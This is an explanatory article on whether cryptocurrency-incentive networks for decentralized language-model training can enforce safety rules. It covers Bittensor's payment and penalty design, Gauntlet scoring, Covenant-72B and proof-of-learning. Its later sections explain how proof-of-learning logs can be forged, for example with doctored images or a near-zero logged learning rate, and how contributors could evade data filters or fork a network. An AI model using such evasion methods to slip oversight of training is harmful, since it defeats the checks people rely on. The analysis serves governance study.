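# Can Token-Incentive Networks Enforce Safety Requirements on Contributed AI Training?

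## What would it mean for a token network to enforce a safety requirement?

A token network for AI training pays people and firms in its own cryptocurrency for supplying computation to train a shared model. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. The network's contributors may be strangers to one another and to whoever started the training. They take part because the tokens are worth money.

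A safety requirement is a rule about contributed training work that is meant to keep the resulting model from doing harm. It might specify which texts a contributor may train on or which jobs they must turn down. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can give such a rule to its staff. A token network has no staff, but it can pay contributors, stop paying them and, in some designs, take away a deposit. To enforce a safety requirement, it would have to use these powers so that even contributors who care only about money follow the rule.

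### How strangers train one model

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, in many small steps so that it gets better at predicting text. Large models need many processors at once, and these usually exchange their adjustments at every step. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

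The remedy is to communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out a procedure that several later systems adapt. Each contributor starts a round with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own portion of the data, for a number of steps that can run into the hundreds. It then works out how far its copy has moved. If $\theta$ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and $\theta_i$ for contributor $i$'s parameters at the end, the difference

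$$\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i$$

is the contributor's *pseudo-gradient*, a definition that *AutoLoCo* (2026) shares. Contributors send only this difference. The network averages the pseudo-gradients, moves the shared model by the average, and everyone begins the next round from the result. Take a single parameter that stands at 0.50. One contributor's training brings it to 0.47 and another's to 0.49. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.03 and 0.01, the average is 0.02, and the simplest update puts the new shared value at 0.48. Douillard and colleagues add momentum, which carries some of the previous rounds' movement into the current one.

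*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces this procedure to federated learning, a way of training on data that sits on many people's devices and that nobody can gather in one place because of privacy or bandwidth. This is awkward for anyone who wants to police training data, because the text stays where it is and the rest of the network receives one summed change per round, after many training steps it did not observe.

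A single company can use the procedure to link its own data centres, as Google did when it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026). Because one developer controls the whole run, a safety rule is an internal instruction. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this *distributed* training and reserves *decentralised* for runs on computers that a community supplies, with no central coordinator, which are also harder for governments to oversee. Some community runs are whitelisted, meaning that an organiser approves each participant. Others are permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware may join, such as the run that produced the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B.

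Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training protocol had fully achieved the goal of having no central coordinator, and later open runs still have central parts. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissionless run with 330 contributor nodes, each holding only a slice of the model. One component, the Authorizer, still admits every newcomer and checks the software package each one runs. Such central parts matter for safety rules because somebody must be able to apply a rule at some point in the system.

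### Paying and punishing with tokens

The tokens that contributors earn are mostly *emissions*, tokens that the network creates and hands out as rewards. Bittensor, for example, is a blockchain that hosts many separate markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rule. Learn Bittensor's *Emission* gives the standard split within a subnet: 41% to the contributors (called miners), 41% to the validators and the people who back them with tokens, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Validators score the contributors' work, and their scores determine who gets how much.

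*Stake* is a quantity of tokens that a participant locks up as a deposit. Eigen Labs, the company behind a staking service called EigenLayer, compares it to the medallion that taxi drivers in some cities need before they can work. Stake may also carry influence, such as votes on the network's rules or extra weight for a validator's scores. The network can penalize a proven fault by destroying or confiscating stake, which is called *slashing*.

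The clearest model of slashing comes from Ethereum, a general-purpose blockchain whose validators check blocks of transactions rather than AI training. Ethereum's guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists three slashable acts. One is proposing and signing two different blocks for the same slot in the chain. The other two are conflicts between a validator's own signed votes. In each case the signatures prove the offence, so nobody has to judge the validator's intent.

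Networks can automate such payments and penalties with *smart contracts*, programs that are stored on a blockchain and run as written. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another Ethereum guide, compares them to a vending machine, where the right inputs guarantee a certain output. A smart contract can hold a deposit and release it when a condition is met on the chain. It can't access information from outside the chain, such as what a contributor trained on, so it depends on an *oracle*, a service that brings such information onto the chain.

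Ethereum punishes validators both by withholding future rewards and by taking ether they have deposited. A validator that misses its turn to propose a block earns nothing for that block, while one that signs two rival blocks loses deposited ether and is removed from the network. If a contributor can lose only future rewards, cheating can cost it no more than its entry fee, its running costs and the income it would have earned. Requiring a deposit raises that limit by the amount deposited.

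Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes an arrangement in between, in which a subnet can lock part of a contributor's entry fee and return it only as the contributor earns rewards. If the validators conclude that the contributor is cheating, they stop scoring it, its rewards stop, and the rest of the deposit stays frozen unless they start scoring it again. The chain itself "never adjudicates miner behavior". The scheme is off until a subnet's owner switches it on. Taostats' *Miner registration collateral* points out that the frozen tokens still belong to the contributor, so this is not slashing in the strict sense.

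The deposit also shrinks as the contributor earns tokens. In one of Bittensor's examples, a contributor pays 10 tokens to enter, of which 9 stay locked, and recovers 0.2 of a token for every token it earns. If all tokens have the same price, it recovers the 9 locked tokens by the time it has earned 45. If validators catch it cheating after that, it loses only future rewards.

### Three requirements and five links

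Three kinds of safety requirement are the natural candidates for such a network. They differ in what they govern.

- *Filter the data.* A contributor must leave certain material out of its training text, such as virology papers that explain how to make a virus spread more easily.
- *Pass an evaluation.* The network pays for a new version of the model only if it passes a safety test, for instance by refusing at least 95 of 100 requests for help with breaking into a computer system.
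- *Refuse a flagged job.* A customer offers tokens for training a model to write messages that trick people out of their bank passwords. The network marks the job as forbidden, and contributors must decline it.

The first rule concerns the training data, the second the trained model, and the third whether the training should happen at all. Enforcing each one requires solving a technical problem that researchers have not yet solved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists identifying problematic data, evaluating models reliably and classifying computing workloads as separate problems.

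Whichever rule a network picks, enforcement needs five things, and they work like links in a chain.

1. *A precise rule.* Contributors and validators can tell beforehand which acts would break it.
2. *Observable evidence.* Breaking the rule leaves a trace that somebody other than the culprit can examine.
3. *An honest verdict.* Whoever examines the trace reports what it shows, even when a false report would pay better.
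4. *A penalty larger than the gain.* Since no network catches every violation, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed what the violation earns.
5. *A rule-maker who is hard to capture or bypass.* Those who profit from violations cannot simply vote the rule away, or take the work somewhere that lacks it.

Signatures provide the first two links, and most of the third, for Ethereum's rule against signing two blocks for one slot, but safety rules for training have no equivalent.

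### One rule, followed through the chain

A hypothetical network is training a model to assist biologists. It adopts the first rule above, which excludes virology papers that explain how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Ines, a contributor, owns a few dozen processors and wants to earn as much as she can.

Ines finds a vaccine study that reports such an experiment in one paragraph, a review article that summarises the methods of ten others, and a doctoral thesis in Portuguese. The rule's wording does not settle whether any of them is forbidden. The network could publish a list of forbidden papers by identification number. The list would be perfectly precise, but it would miss a second copy of a paper under another number, and it would show anyone with bad intentions what to read. Alternatively, the network could supply a program that scores each document and excludes everything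 above a threshold. The program would catch copies, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, and a strict one would exclude useful vaccine research.

Suppose the network settles on the program. In one round, Ines trains on ten million words, and a forbidden paper makes up 5,000 of them, or one part in 2,000. She sends a single pseudo-gradient, in which the paper's effect is mixed with the effect of everything else. She can hand over a list of her files, but the list contains only what she chose to declare. Because the rule is a prohibition, the evidence has to show that she trained on the declared files *and on nothing else*, which is much harder than showing that she used a particular file.

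Suppose a validator obtains Ines's real files and finds the review article among them. He thinks it breaks the rule, but a second validator thinks it is a harmless survey that the program misjudged. A smart contract cannot settle this because it has no access to the article and would have to rely on someone's report. Designers of staking systems know this difficulty from simpler cases. According to EigenLayer's *EIGEN Token Overview*, ordinary staking on EigenLayer can secure services whose faults are objectively attributable and provable. Figment's *EIGEN Tokenomics* gives an example outside that class, in which a service reports the wrong price for bitcoin. Outside observers can easily agree that the price is wrong, but the fault is complicated to write down as a slashing rule. With the review article, even the observers may disagree. The validators also have their own interests. One may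 own some of Ines's processors, and another may notice that nobody pays him for the time he spends checking files.

Suppose the verdict is honest and validators catch one violation in 50. Leaving the filter off saves Ines work and improves her scores a little, a gain worth 2 tokens a round. The penalty then has to exceed 100 tokens to deter her. If her deposit is 10 tokens, her expected loss is 0.2 tokens a round, so she will leave the filter off. Raising the deposit helps against Ines. It does much less against somebody who wants a model that knows how to make viruses spread and considers the deposit a small price for it, because his gain lies outside the network and the network cannot measure it.

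The remaining risk is that the people who set the rule will change it. If the filter makes the biology model slightly worse and the tokens slightly less valuable, token holders have a reason to vote to suspend it, and a few large holders may have enough votes to do so. Ines could also avoid the rule without winning a vote. If the code and the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) are public, she and some others can start a *fork*, a copy of the network that continues under different rules. The original network could still fully enforce its rule while the fork trained its model on the forbidden papers.

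### Correct computation and safe results

Cryptographic methods can prove that a distant computer did a calculation as agreed, but not that the resulting model is safe. For one round of training, such a proof would show that $\theta_i$ is the result of running the agreed program, for the agreed number of steps, on a particular set of data, starting from $\theta$. It would not cover what people can do with the model afterwards, which determines whether the model is safe. Ines could train on every forbidden paper, make no error in any step, and produce a valid proof. Another contributor could skip half of its steps and send in a pseudo-gradient padded with noise. The proof would fail, yet the model might be no more dangerous than before.

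Proofs of correct computation can still help enforce a safety requirement, but how much they help depends on the requirement. They could help most with the data rule. If someone has inspected a fixed set of files, and a proof shows that the training used exactly those files, then the contributor obeyed the filter. The model may still be dangerous, because it can piece together much of what the forbidden papers contain from permitted textbooks. For the evaluation rule, a proof could show that the test ran properly on the right model and gave a score of 96, but not that the test included the right questions. A proof could do almost nothing about the flagged job, because running a job correctly doesn't make it acceptable if contributors ought to refuse it. Reuel and colleagues' catalogue lists proof of learning (evidence that a party performed the training it claims) separately from the verification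 of a model's properties.

Bittensor's documentation gives an example of the same gap outside AI safety. A subnet pays for trading signals according to their Sortino ratio, which measures return relative to losses. The ratio cannot detect a strategy that makes small, steady gains while risking a rare, ruinous loss. Such a strategy ranks near the top for months, collects its emissions and then collapses, even though the validators may have calculated the ratio correctly every time.

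## What do existing networks pay contributors for?

The permissionless run that produced Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to decide whom to pay and whose work to use. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* in enough detail to trace a payment to the act that earned it. They first used it on a Bittensor subnet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who registered or what hardware they had. Gauntlet pays contributors mainly for how much their pseudo-gradients improve the model's predictions. Most of its other parts are meant to stop people from collecting that payment without doing the work.

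### How Gauntlet turns an update into a payment

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts a piece of text, so a lower loss is better. To score contributor $p$, a validator measures the shared model's loss on a random sample $D$ of the training data, applies that contributor's pseudo-gradient alone, and measures again. The improvement is the LossScore:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D)$$

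Here $L$ is the loss and $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the LossScore is 0.004. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. The validator keeps $\beta$ smaller than the step the network takes in the real update. One contributor's pseudo-gradient is noisier than an average of many, so a large trial step can give a useful update a poor score.

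Raw LossScores vary from round to round, even when a contributor changes nothing. Validators also lack the time to test everyone, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run they tested five contributors a round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested contributors by LossScore and uses only the ranking. OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, then raises the ratings of those who placed well and lowers the rest. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a contributor that trained on 800,000 text tokens a round pulled well ahead of one that trained on the standard 400,000. (Text tokens are word fragments, unrelated to the tokens that networks pay out.) A contributor whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date fell behind.

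A good rating alone would be easy to steal. Contributors can see one another's pseudo-gradients, so a lazy one could copy somebody else's and submit it before the round closes, or register twice and send the same work under both names. Gauntlet's answer is to assign each contributor its own portion of data in every round. The validator computes the LossScore on the assigned portion and on random data, and keeps a running average $\mu_p$ of which one came out ahead:

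$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma \mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\!\left(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p^{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D^{\text{random}})\right)$$

The sign is +1 (a pass) if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 (a failure) if it helped more on the random data. A higher $\gamma$ makes the average change more slowly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an average of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a pass and drops to 0.35 after a failure. A contributor who ignores the assigned data passes about half the time by chance, so their average stays near zero.

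Validators also run fast checks, which take little compute, on a larger group of contributors. A contributor fails if its pseudo-gradient arrives outside the permitted window, doesn't arrive at all or has the wrong format. It also fails if the validator estimates, by comparing a handful of parameters, that their two copies of the model are more than three updates apart. Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so four failures in a row leave 32% of it.

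The contributor's overall score is $\mu_p$ times its OpenSkill rating. If $S_p$ stands for that score and $S_{\min}$ for the lowest score in the group, contributor $p$ receives this share of the reward:

$$x_p = \frac{(S_p - S_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (S_k - S_{\min})^2}$$

If three contributors score 10, 8 and 4, subtracting the lowest score leaves 6, 4 and 0, and squaring gives 36, 16 and 0. They receive 69%, 31% and 0% of the reward. Without squaring, the top two would receive 60% and 40%.

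The exponent of 2 is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many weak entries. Suppose halving an entry's hardware halves its lead over the lowest score. One entry with a lead of 6 then counts for 36, while two entries with leads of 3 count for 9 each, or 18 together.

Scores also determine who influences the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the network averaged the pseudo-gradients of the top 15 scorers with equal weight and did not use anyone else's.

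### What the formula leaves open

No term in these formulas depends on what the training text is about. Lidin and colleagues expressly allow contributors to vary their data and training settings, and regard this freedom as an advantage. They criticise existing proof-of-learning schemes for not accounting for contributors who improve on the prescribed procedure, for instance by using more data than specified. Their starter script processed about 400,000 text tokens per contributor per round, but they made the rounds long enough for a single good processor to handle more.

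Contributors seem to have responded to this incentive, since for the first half of the run the model learned faster than a conventionally trained comparison model. Lidin and colleagues could not measure how much text each contributor used, but they estimate that the whole run used between 100 and 200 billion tokens. Since the organisers know the quantity of text only to within a factor of two, they cannot know what it contained.

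The assigned-data test gives evidence that Ines trained on the text she was given, but not that she left out the forbidden virology papers. If she adds one, her update will still help more on her assigned data than on random data, so she will pass. Her LossScore will also barely change if the network has filtered its own dataset, because the validator's random sample will contain no such papers.

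The formula can even lower the income of contributors who comply with a safety requirement. Suppose the middle contributor in the example above applies a filter that also removes some useful text, and its score slips from 8 to 7.5. Its share of the reward falls from 31% to 25%, so a score about 6% lower cuts its income by more than a sixth. The loss would disappear if every contributor applied the same filter, but each could then earn more by quietly stopping while the others continued.

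Gauntlet has some protection against sabotage. It rescales the pseudo-gradients so that nobody can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. This limits how far one contributor can push the model in a round, but an update that lowers the loss and also teaches the model something dangerous still scores well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect.

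### Covenant-72B and its central parts

Gauntlet's largest test was the training of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026. Covenant AI has since left Bittensor. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors trained the model on about 1.1 trillion text tokens over ordinary internet connections. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work in a round and the network used the work of 16.9. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

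The run was permissionless, but the organisers expected each contributor to have at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. This kept the number of contributors small.

The report compares the finished model with two models trained in conventional data centres. The scores are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLM360 K2 (65B) |
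|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B and K2, although LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as much text. Those two models date from 2023 and 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of all three. Still, strangers working for tokens produced a usable large model, so it matters where someone could have attached a safety rule to the run.

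One place to apply a filter is the data supply. The organisers converted all the text into tokens in advance and stored it in files called shards, which contributors downloaded. Filtering the shards would cover everyone who ran the standard software and require no effort from them, but it would not stop a contributor from mixing in their own files.

In the implementation that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the most stake supplies the list of contributors whose updates count and the checkpoints from which newcomers start. Contributors who average a different set of updates drift away from that validator's copy of the model and fail the drift check, so they have a reason to follow the list. The validator could remove a rule-breaker from the list immediately, but it would first have to know who had broken the rule. Whoever controlled the validator could also remove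 honest contributors just as easily. Lidin and colleagues note that future versions could decentralise these functions.

Contributors to Covenant-72B also exchanged all their updates through commercial cloud storage. Each uploaded its pseudo-gradients to an account with Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and the others downloaded them. Cloudflare could close an account if a court or a government ordered it to. However, it would have access only to the compressed updates that the validator receives, not to the training text. The network could also move to another provider, because Gauntlet works with any storage service that supports a common standard.

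After the open run ended, the team fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion text tokens to turn it into a chat assistant. The team did this offline with examples it chose, so it had the same control as an ordinary developer. This would be the natural stage at which to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the team also published the checkpoints from before the fine-tuning under a permissive licence, so anyone can use a version without any refusal training added at this stage.

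Of these controls, only the validator's list works through token payments. The others depend on a company that prepares the data, rents the storage and finishes the model. A safety rule attached to them would resemble a normal AI developer's internal instruction, and it would last only as long as the network kept that central team.

### Who decides how much a subnet can pay

Gauntlet divides a subnet's rewards among its contributors, but the value of those rewards depends on the rest of Bittensor. The chain's main token is TAO. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the chain creates half a TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day. Contributors earn their subnet's own token, called alpha. They can exchange it for TAO in the subnet's *liquidity pool*, a reserve of both tokens that anyone can trade with at a price set by a formula. The chain adds the new TAO to these pools or uses it to buy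 alpha from them, which supports alpha's value. Contributors receive 41% of a subnet's alpha by default, but the subnet's owner can now change the split as long as contributors keep at least 33%.

The division of new TAO among subnets starts from the price of alpha. The chain smooths each subnet's price over time, to blunt sudden waves of buying, and divides it by the sum of all subnets' smoothed prices. It reduces the result for subnets that withhold rewards from their contributors. If $s_i$ is subnet $i$'s share at that point, the chain multiplies it by a factor called the emission gate:

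$$g_i = \frac{1}{1 + (m / s_i)^3}$$

By default, the midpoint $m$ is the 32nd-highest share. A subnet at the midpoint keeps half its share, one at twice the midpoint keeps eight ninths, and one at half the midpoint keeps one ninth. The chain then rescales the reduced shares to add up to 100%.

Trading has a large effect near the midpoint. If $m$ is 1%, the gate cuts a subnet's 1% share to 0.5%. If people then buy enough of the subnet's alpha to double its share to 2%, the gate leaves 1.78%, so its allocation before the final rescaling is more than three and a half times as large.

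Bittensor added the gate in July 2026 because subnets that nobody used were still collecting TAO. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) estimated from live prices that the gate would raise the top eight subnets' share of the TAO paid to subnets from 32.8% to 52.7%, and cut the share of the 94 subnets below the midpoint from 38.4% to 12.5%.

The formula changed three times in nine months, which would make it an unstable basis for a safety rule. According to Learn Bittensor, from November 2025 to June 2026 the chain paid subnets based on how much TAO people staked in them minus what they withdrew, regardless of their prices. The midpoint has also moved. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* found it at the 18th-ranked subnet on 27 July 2026, under an earlier way of calculating it.

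Under all of these versions, people who buy and hold tokens determine how much a subnet can pay. If they value benchmark scores and a safety filter lowers those scores slightly, the price of alpha falls and every contributor on the subnet earns less, including those who had no part in the decision to filter. Buyers who valued safety would raise the price instead. The chain has no safety measure of its own, so payments reflect whatever buyers prefer.

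### What participants can lose

Bittensor's current documentation describes something milder than the slashing that Lidin and colleagues seem to describe. They call a validator's stake tokens placed at risk and mention penalties for dishonest or faulty behaviour.

A validator whose scores differ from the others' earns less. The chain takes the stake-weighted median of all validators' scores, reduces any score above it, and by default pays validators according to the resulting scores. Bittensor's *Staking* describes no procedure for confiscating stake. It also states that "There is no unbonding period", so holders can withdraw their tokens immediately unless they have chosen to lock them. Learn Bittensor's *Glossary*, updated in August 2026, defines deregistration for poor performance but has no entry for slashing.

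None of these documents explicitly rules out slashing, but together they leave little doubt that a participant who misbehaves loses income but keeps its stake. Immediate withdrawal would also make slashing hard to introduce, because a validator that expected a penalty could withdraw its tokens before anyone had finished examining the evidence.

Contributors have even less to lose. They pay a nonrefundable registration fee to join a subnet, according to Learn Bittensor's *Miner*. Where a subnet has switched on the registration collateral described earlier, part of that fee becomes a deposit that the chain can freeze. Otherwise, they risk low scores followed by eviction. Bittensor's *The network* explains that a subnet has 256 places by default and, once it is full, each newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant who is past an initial grace period. The evicted contributor can pay again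 and come back. If someone like Ines is caught, she therefore loses the cost of a second registration and the income she misses in between.

### Other training networks

IOTA, another Bittensor subnet for training language models, pays on a different principle. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each contributor holds only a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to whoever holds the next layers. A central program, the Orchestrator, assigns the layers and signals when contributors should merge their work.

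Contributors earn a fixed amount for completing each backward pass, the half of a training step that calculates how the parameters should change. Validators pick contributors at random, re-run part of their work and compare the results. Contributors do not know when they are being checked, and the penalty is again lost income. The credit for each pass expires after a set time, so a contributor that stops working soon stops earning.

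Gauntlet rewards a better result however the contributor got it, while IOTA rewards following the procedure. Quinque and colleagues accept that IOTA's approach leaves contributors no room to improve the algorithm. The stricter design has an advantage in enforcing a safety rule about data. The network would need to watch only the contributors who hold the first layer, because only they read the training text. A validator that re-runs their work needs the same text and could check it against a list of forbidden papers. The 2025 design includes no such check, but Quinque and colleagues presented it as preliminary, ahead of the production release, so the live rules may have changed.

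Two other well-known projects used whitelists, which allow only approved contributors to take part, according to Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B report. They were INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network. An organiser who approves each contributor can make a safety rule a condition of entry and expel violators without any token penalty. But whitelisting doesn't determine what a network pays for, so whether Prime Intellect or Psyche attaches a safety condition to its payments in late 2026 is a separate question. The same question applies to Gensyn, a company building a blockchain network for machine-learning work.

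The payment rules of Gauntlet, IOTA's 2025 design and the Bittensor chain contain no safety condition. Bittensor hosts a subnet, Trishool, that pays for work on testing models' safety, but the chain does not make any other subnet's pay depend on the results.

The closest equivalent on Bittensor is an informal punishment for whole subnets. According to Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, from March 2026, validators have long enforced norms of conduct by giving all their scores to a key that belongs to the subnet's owner. The chain then withholds the contributors' rewards, and the owner does not receive them either. The subnet also loses part of its TAO, according to Learn Bittensor's *Miner Burn*.

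The draft targets "malicious, irresponsible, or otherwise harmful" behaviour, which could include training a dangerous model. An earlier version, from February 2026, focused more on how subnets treat the people who work for them or hold their tokens, and on owners who collect emissions without building anything. In that version, Bittensor also stressed that the code is not an official body of law and that each validator decides independently whether to act. If enough validators acted against a subnet that was training on forbidden papers, all its contributors would lose their pay, whether or not they had followed the rule.

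## Can a contributor prove that it ran the training it claims?

A network needs evidence of how each contributor trained if it is to punish only those who broke a rule. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a record that would supply this evidence, with two uses in mind. The first was to settle disputes over who owns a model. If a thief claims to have trained a stolen model, only the rightful owner can produce a record of the training. The second was to check the work of strangers who each train part of a model, as in a token network.

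Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run were far too slow for large models, so Jia and colleagues looked for evidence in the training process itself that would take less computation. A training run produces thousands of intermediate versions of the model, which someone who has only the final version does not know. If inventing a believable sequence of these versions takes as much computation as training, having one is good evidence of having trained the model.

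### How the 2021 protocol works

The trainer keeps a log. It saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps, and for every step it records which dataset items it used, a commitment to those items (a short fingerprint that would expose a later swap), and the settings. The most important setting for what follows is the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the model. The trainer encrypts the log so only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish a dated signature so nobody else can claim to have made the log first.

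The verifier then works through four checks.

1. It examines the starting point. The first parameters must look like random draws from a standard distribution or come with a proof-of-learning of their own. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and call the stolen version a lucky start.
2. It measures how far the model moved between neighbouring checkpoints. In each *epoch*, or pass through the dataset, it picks out the few largest moves.
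3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, compares the data with the commitments, and repeats the $k$ steps.
4. It compares its own result, $\theta'_{t+k}$, with the checkpoint in the log, $\theta_{t+k}$, and accepts the move if they are close enough:

$$d(\theta_{t+k}, \theta'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

Checking the largest steps first guards against a thief who trains a fresh model for a while, switches to a stolen one, and trains that a little further. Every step is genuine except the switch. Jia and colleagues' test runs had 78,000 steps, so a verifier that repeated 200 of them at random would find the switch about once in 390 attempts. But the switch changes the model far more than any real training step, so the verifier can find it with the same amount of work by repeating the largest step in each of the 200 epochs.

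For their tests, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training pictures. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, and Covenant-72B has roughly 270,000 times as many.

### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Two contributors who honestly run the same training step usually get slightly different numbers. Processors round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a processor keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can differ between chips, software libraries and even runs on the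 same machine.

These differences start out tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues measured them on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. When they repeated single steps of ResNet-20's training, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, the error was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would have been.

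Some software can force a processor to do certain operations in a fixed order. This reduced ResNet-20's error over a whole run to 0.569, but it made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50, probably because most of that model's noise came from operations the software did not control.

The verifier therefore has to repeat short stretches of training and choose a $\delta$ above the largest honest error and well below 1. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting $\delta$ to the average size of a few single training updates.

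The tolerance also makes the log large. If results matched exactly, the trainer could submit a short fingerprint of each checkpoint. But two models that differ in one digit have completely different fingerprints, so the verifier needs the checkpoints themselves. One checkpoint of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Uploading it over a typical home connection would take more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes for one of Covenant-72B's rounds.

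Jia and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that forging a log takes at least as much computation as honest training. Their argument concerns a thief who works backwards from the stolen model. To undo one step, the thief has to find earlier parameters from which a training step would lead to the present ones. Testing even a single guess requires computing a training step, so going backwards takes at least as much computation as going forwards. In their experiments, it took roughly ten times as much. The conjecture covers only thieves who try to reconstruct a genuine training path.

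### Cheaper forgeries

Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a forger does not need a genuine training path. The forger invents checkpoints between a random start and the stolen model, spaced so closely that each gap is smaller than $\delta$. The forger then alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until training on them hardly moves the model. When the verifier repeats the training from one invented checkpoint to the next, it ends up almost where it began, so the next checkpoint is within the tolerance.

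Most of the computation in a training step goes into the *gradient*, the direction in which to change the parameters. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each forged step and 78,000 for the whole honest run on CIFAR-10, so forging a log of up to about 2,500 steps takes less computation than training honestly. They also timed the attack, and the table gives the approximate number of forged steps for which the log both passed the check and took less time to make than an honest one.

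| Pictures | Basic attack | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The honest run on ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures, had 20,200 steps. A forged log can be nearly that long, so requiring a minimum length would not stop the attack. An earlier variant, which tried to reach the stolen model in one doctored jump, failed, with an error on CIFAR-10 about eight times that of an honest log.

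Several of the protocol's inventors disputed how much this showed. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, pointed out that the errors in the attack paper were about a tenth of those they had measured between two machines. They could reproduce such small errors only by training and checking on the same machine. Zhang and colleagues had also let the attacker save a checkpoint every 100 steps, although the verifier is supposed to set that interval. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the attack on CIFAR-100 failed. Fang and colleagues concluded that the protocol would be much safer if trainers published only fingerprints of their data, because a forger would then have no pictures to alter.

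In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, the same group (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) described a forgery that needs no training data. They observe that nearly all the effort in Zhang's attack goes into keeping the model's weights almost unchanged during training updates. A forger can get the same effect by writing a learning rate close to zero in the log. The forger can then use any data and place the checkpoints on a straight line from a random start to the stolen model.

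By Fang and colleagues' count, training honestly for 100 steps takes about as much compute as running the model 300 times on a batch of data, while forging those steps takes about as much as running it once. The forgery takes less than one-fortieth of the compute of Zhang's method, and it passed even when the verifier reran every stretch of training in the log with a tolerance of 0.008.

Their other forgery exploits the verifier's rule of checking the largest moves. The forger does a handful of real training steps in each epoch and makes them larger than the invented ones. In the test, the verifier checked five moves per epoch, and all five were genuine every time. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness in 2021 and suggested adding some random checks.

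Fang and colleagues also offer a partial repair, which is to let the tolerance shrink with the size of the move. If $g$ is the move in the log and $g'$ is the move that the verifier computes, the verifier accepts only if

$$\|g - g'\| < \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

For example, an honest move of 0.050 passes if the verifier reproduces it to within 0.002. If a forged move is 0.001 and the verifier's own move is 0.00001, the difference is about 0.001. That is below the fixed tolerance of 0.008 but far above 0.00001, so the verifier rejects the forgery. In their experiments, this rule rejected both the near-zero forgery and Zhang's, and it still accepted a model that they had honestly trained with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual.

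### The learning-theory obstacle

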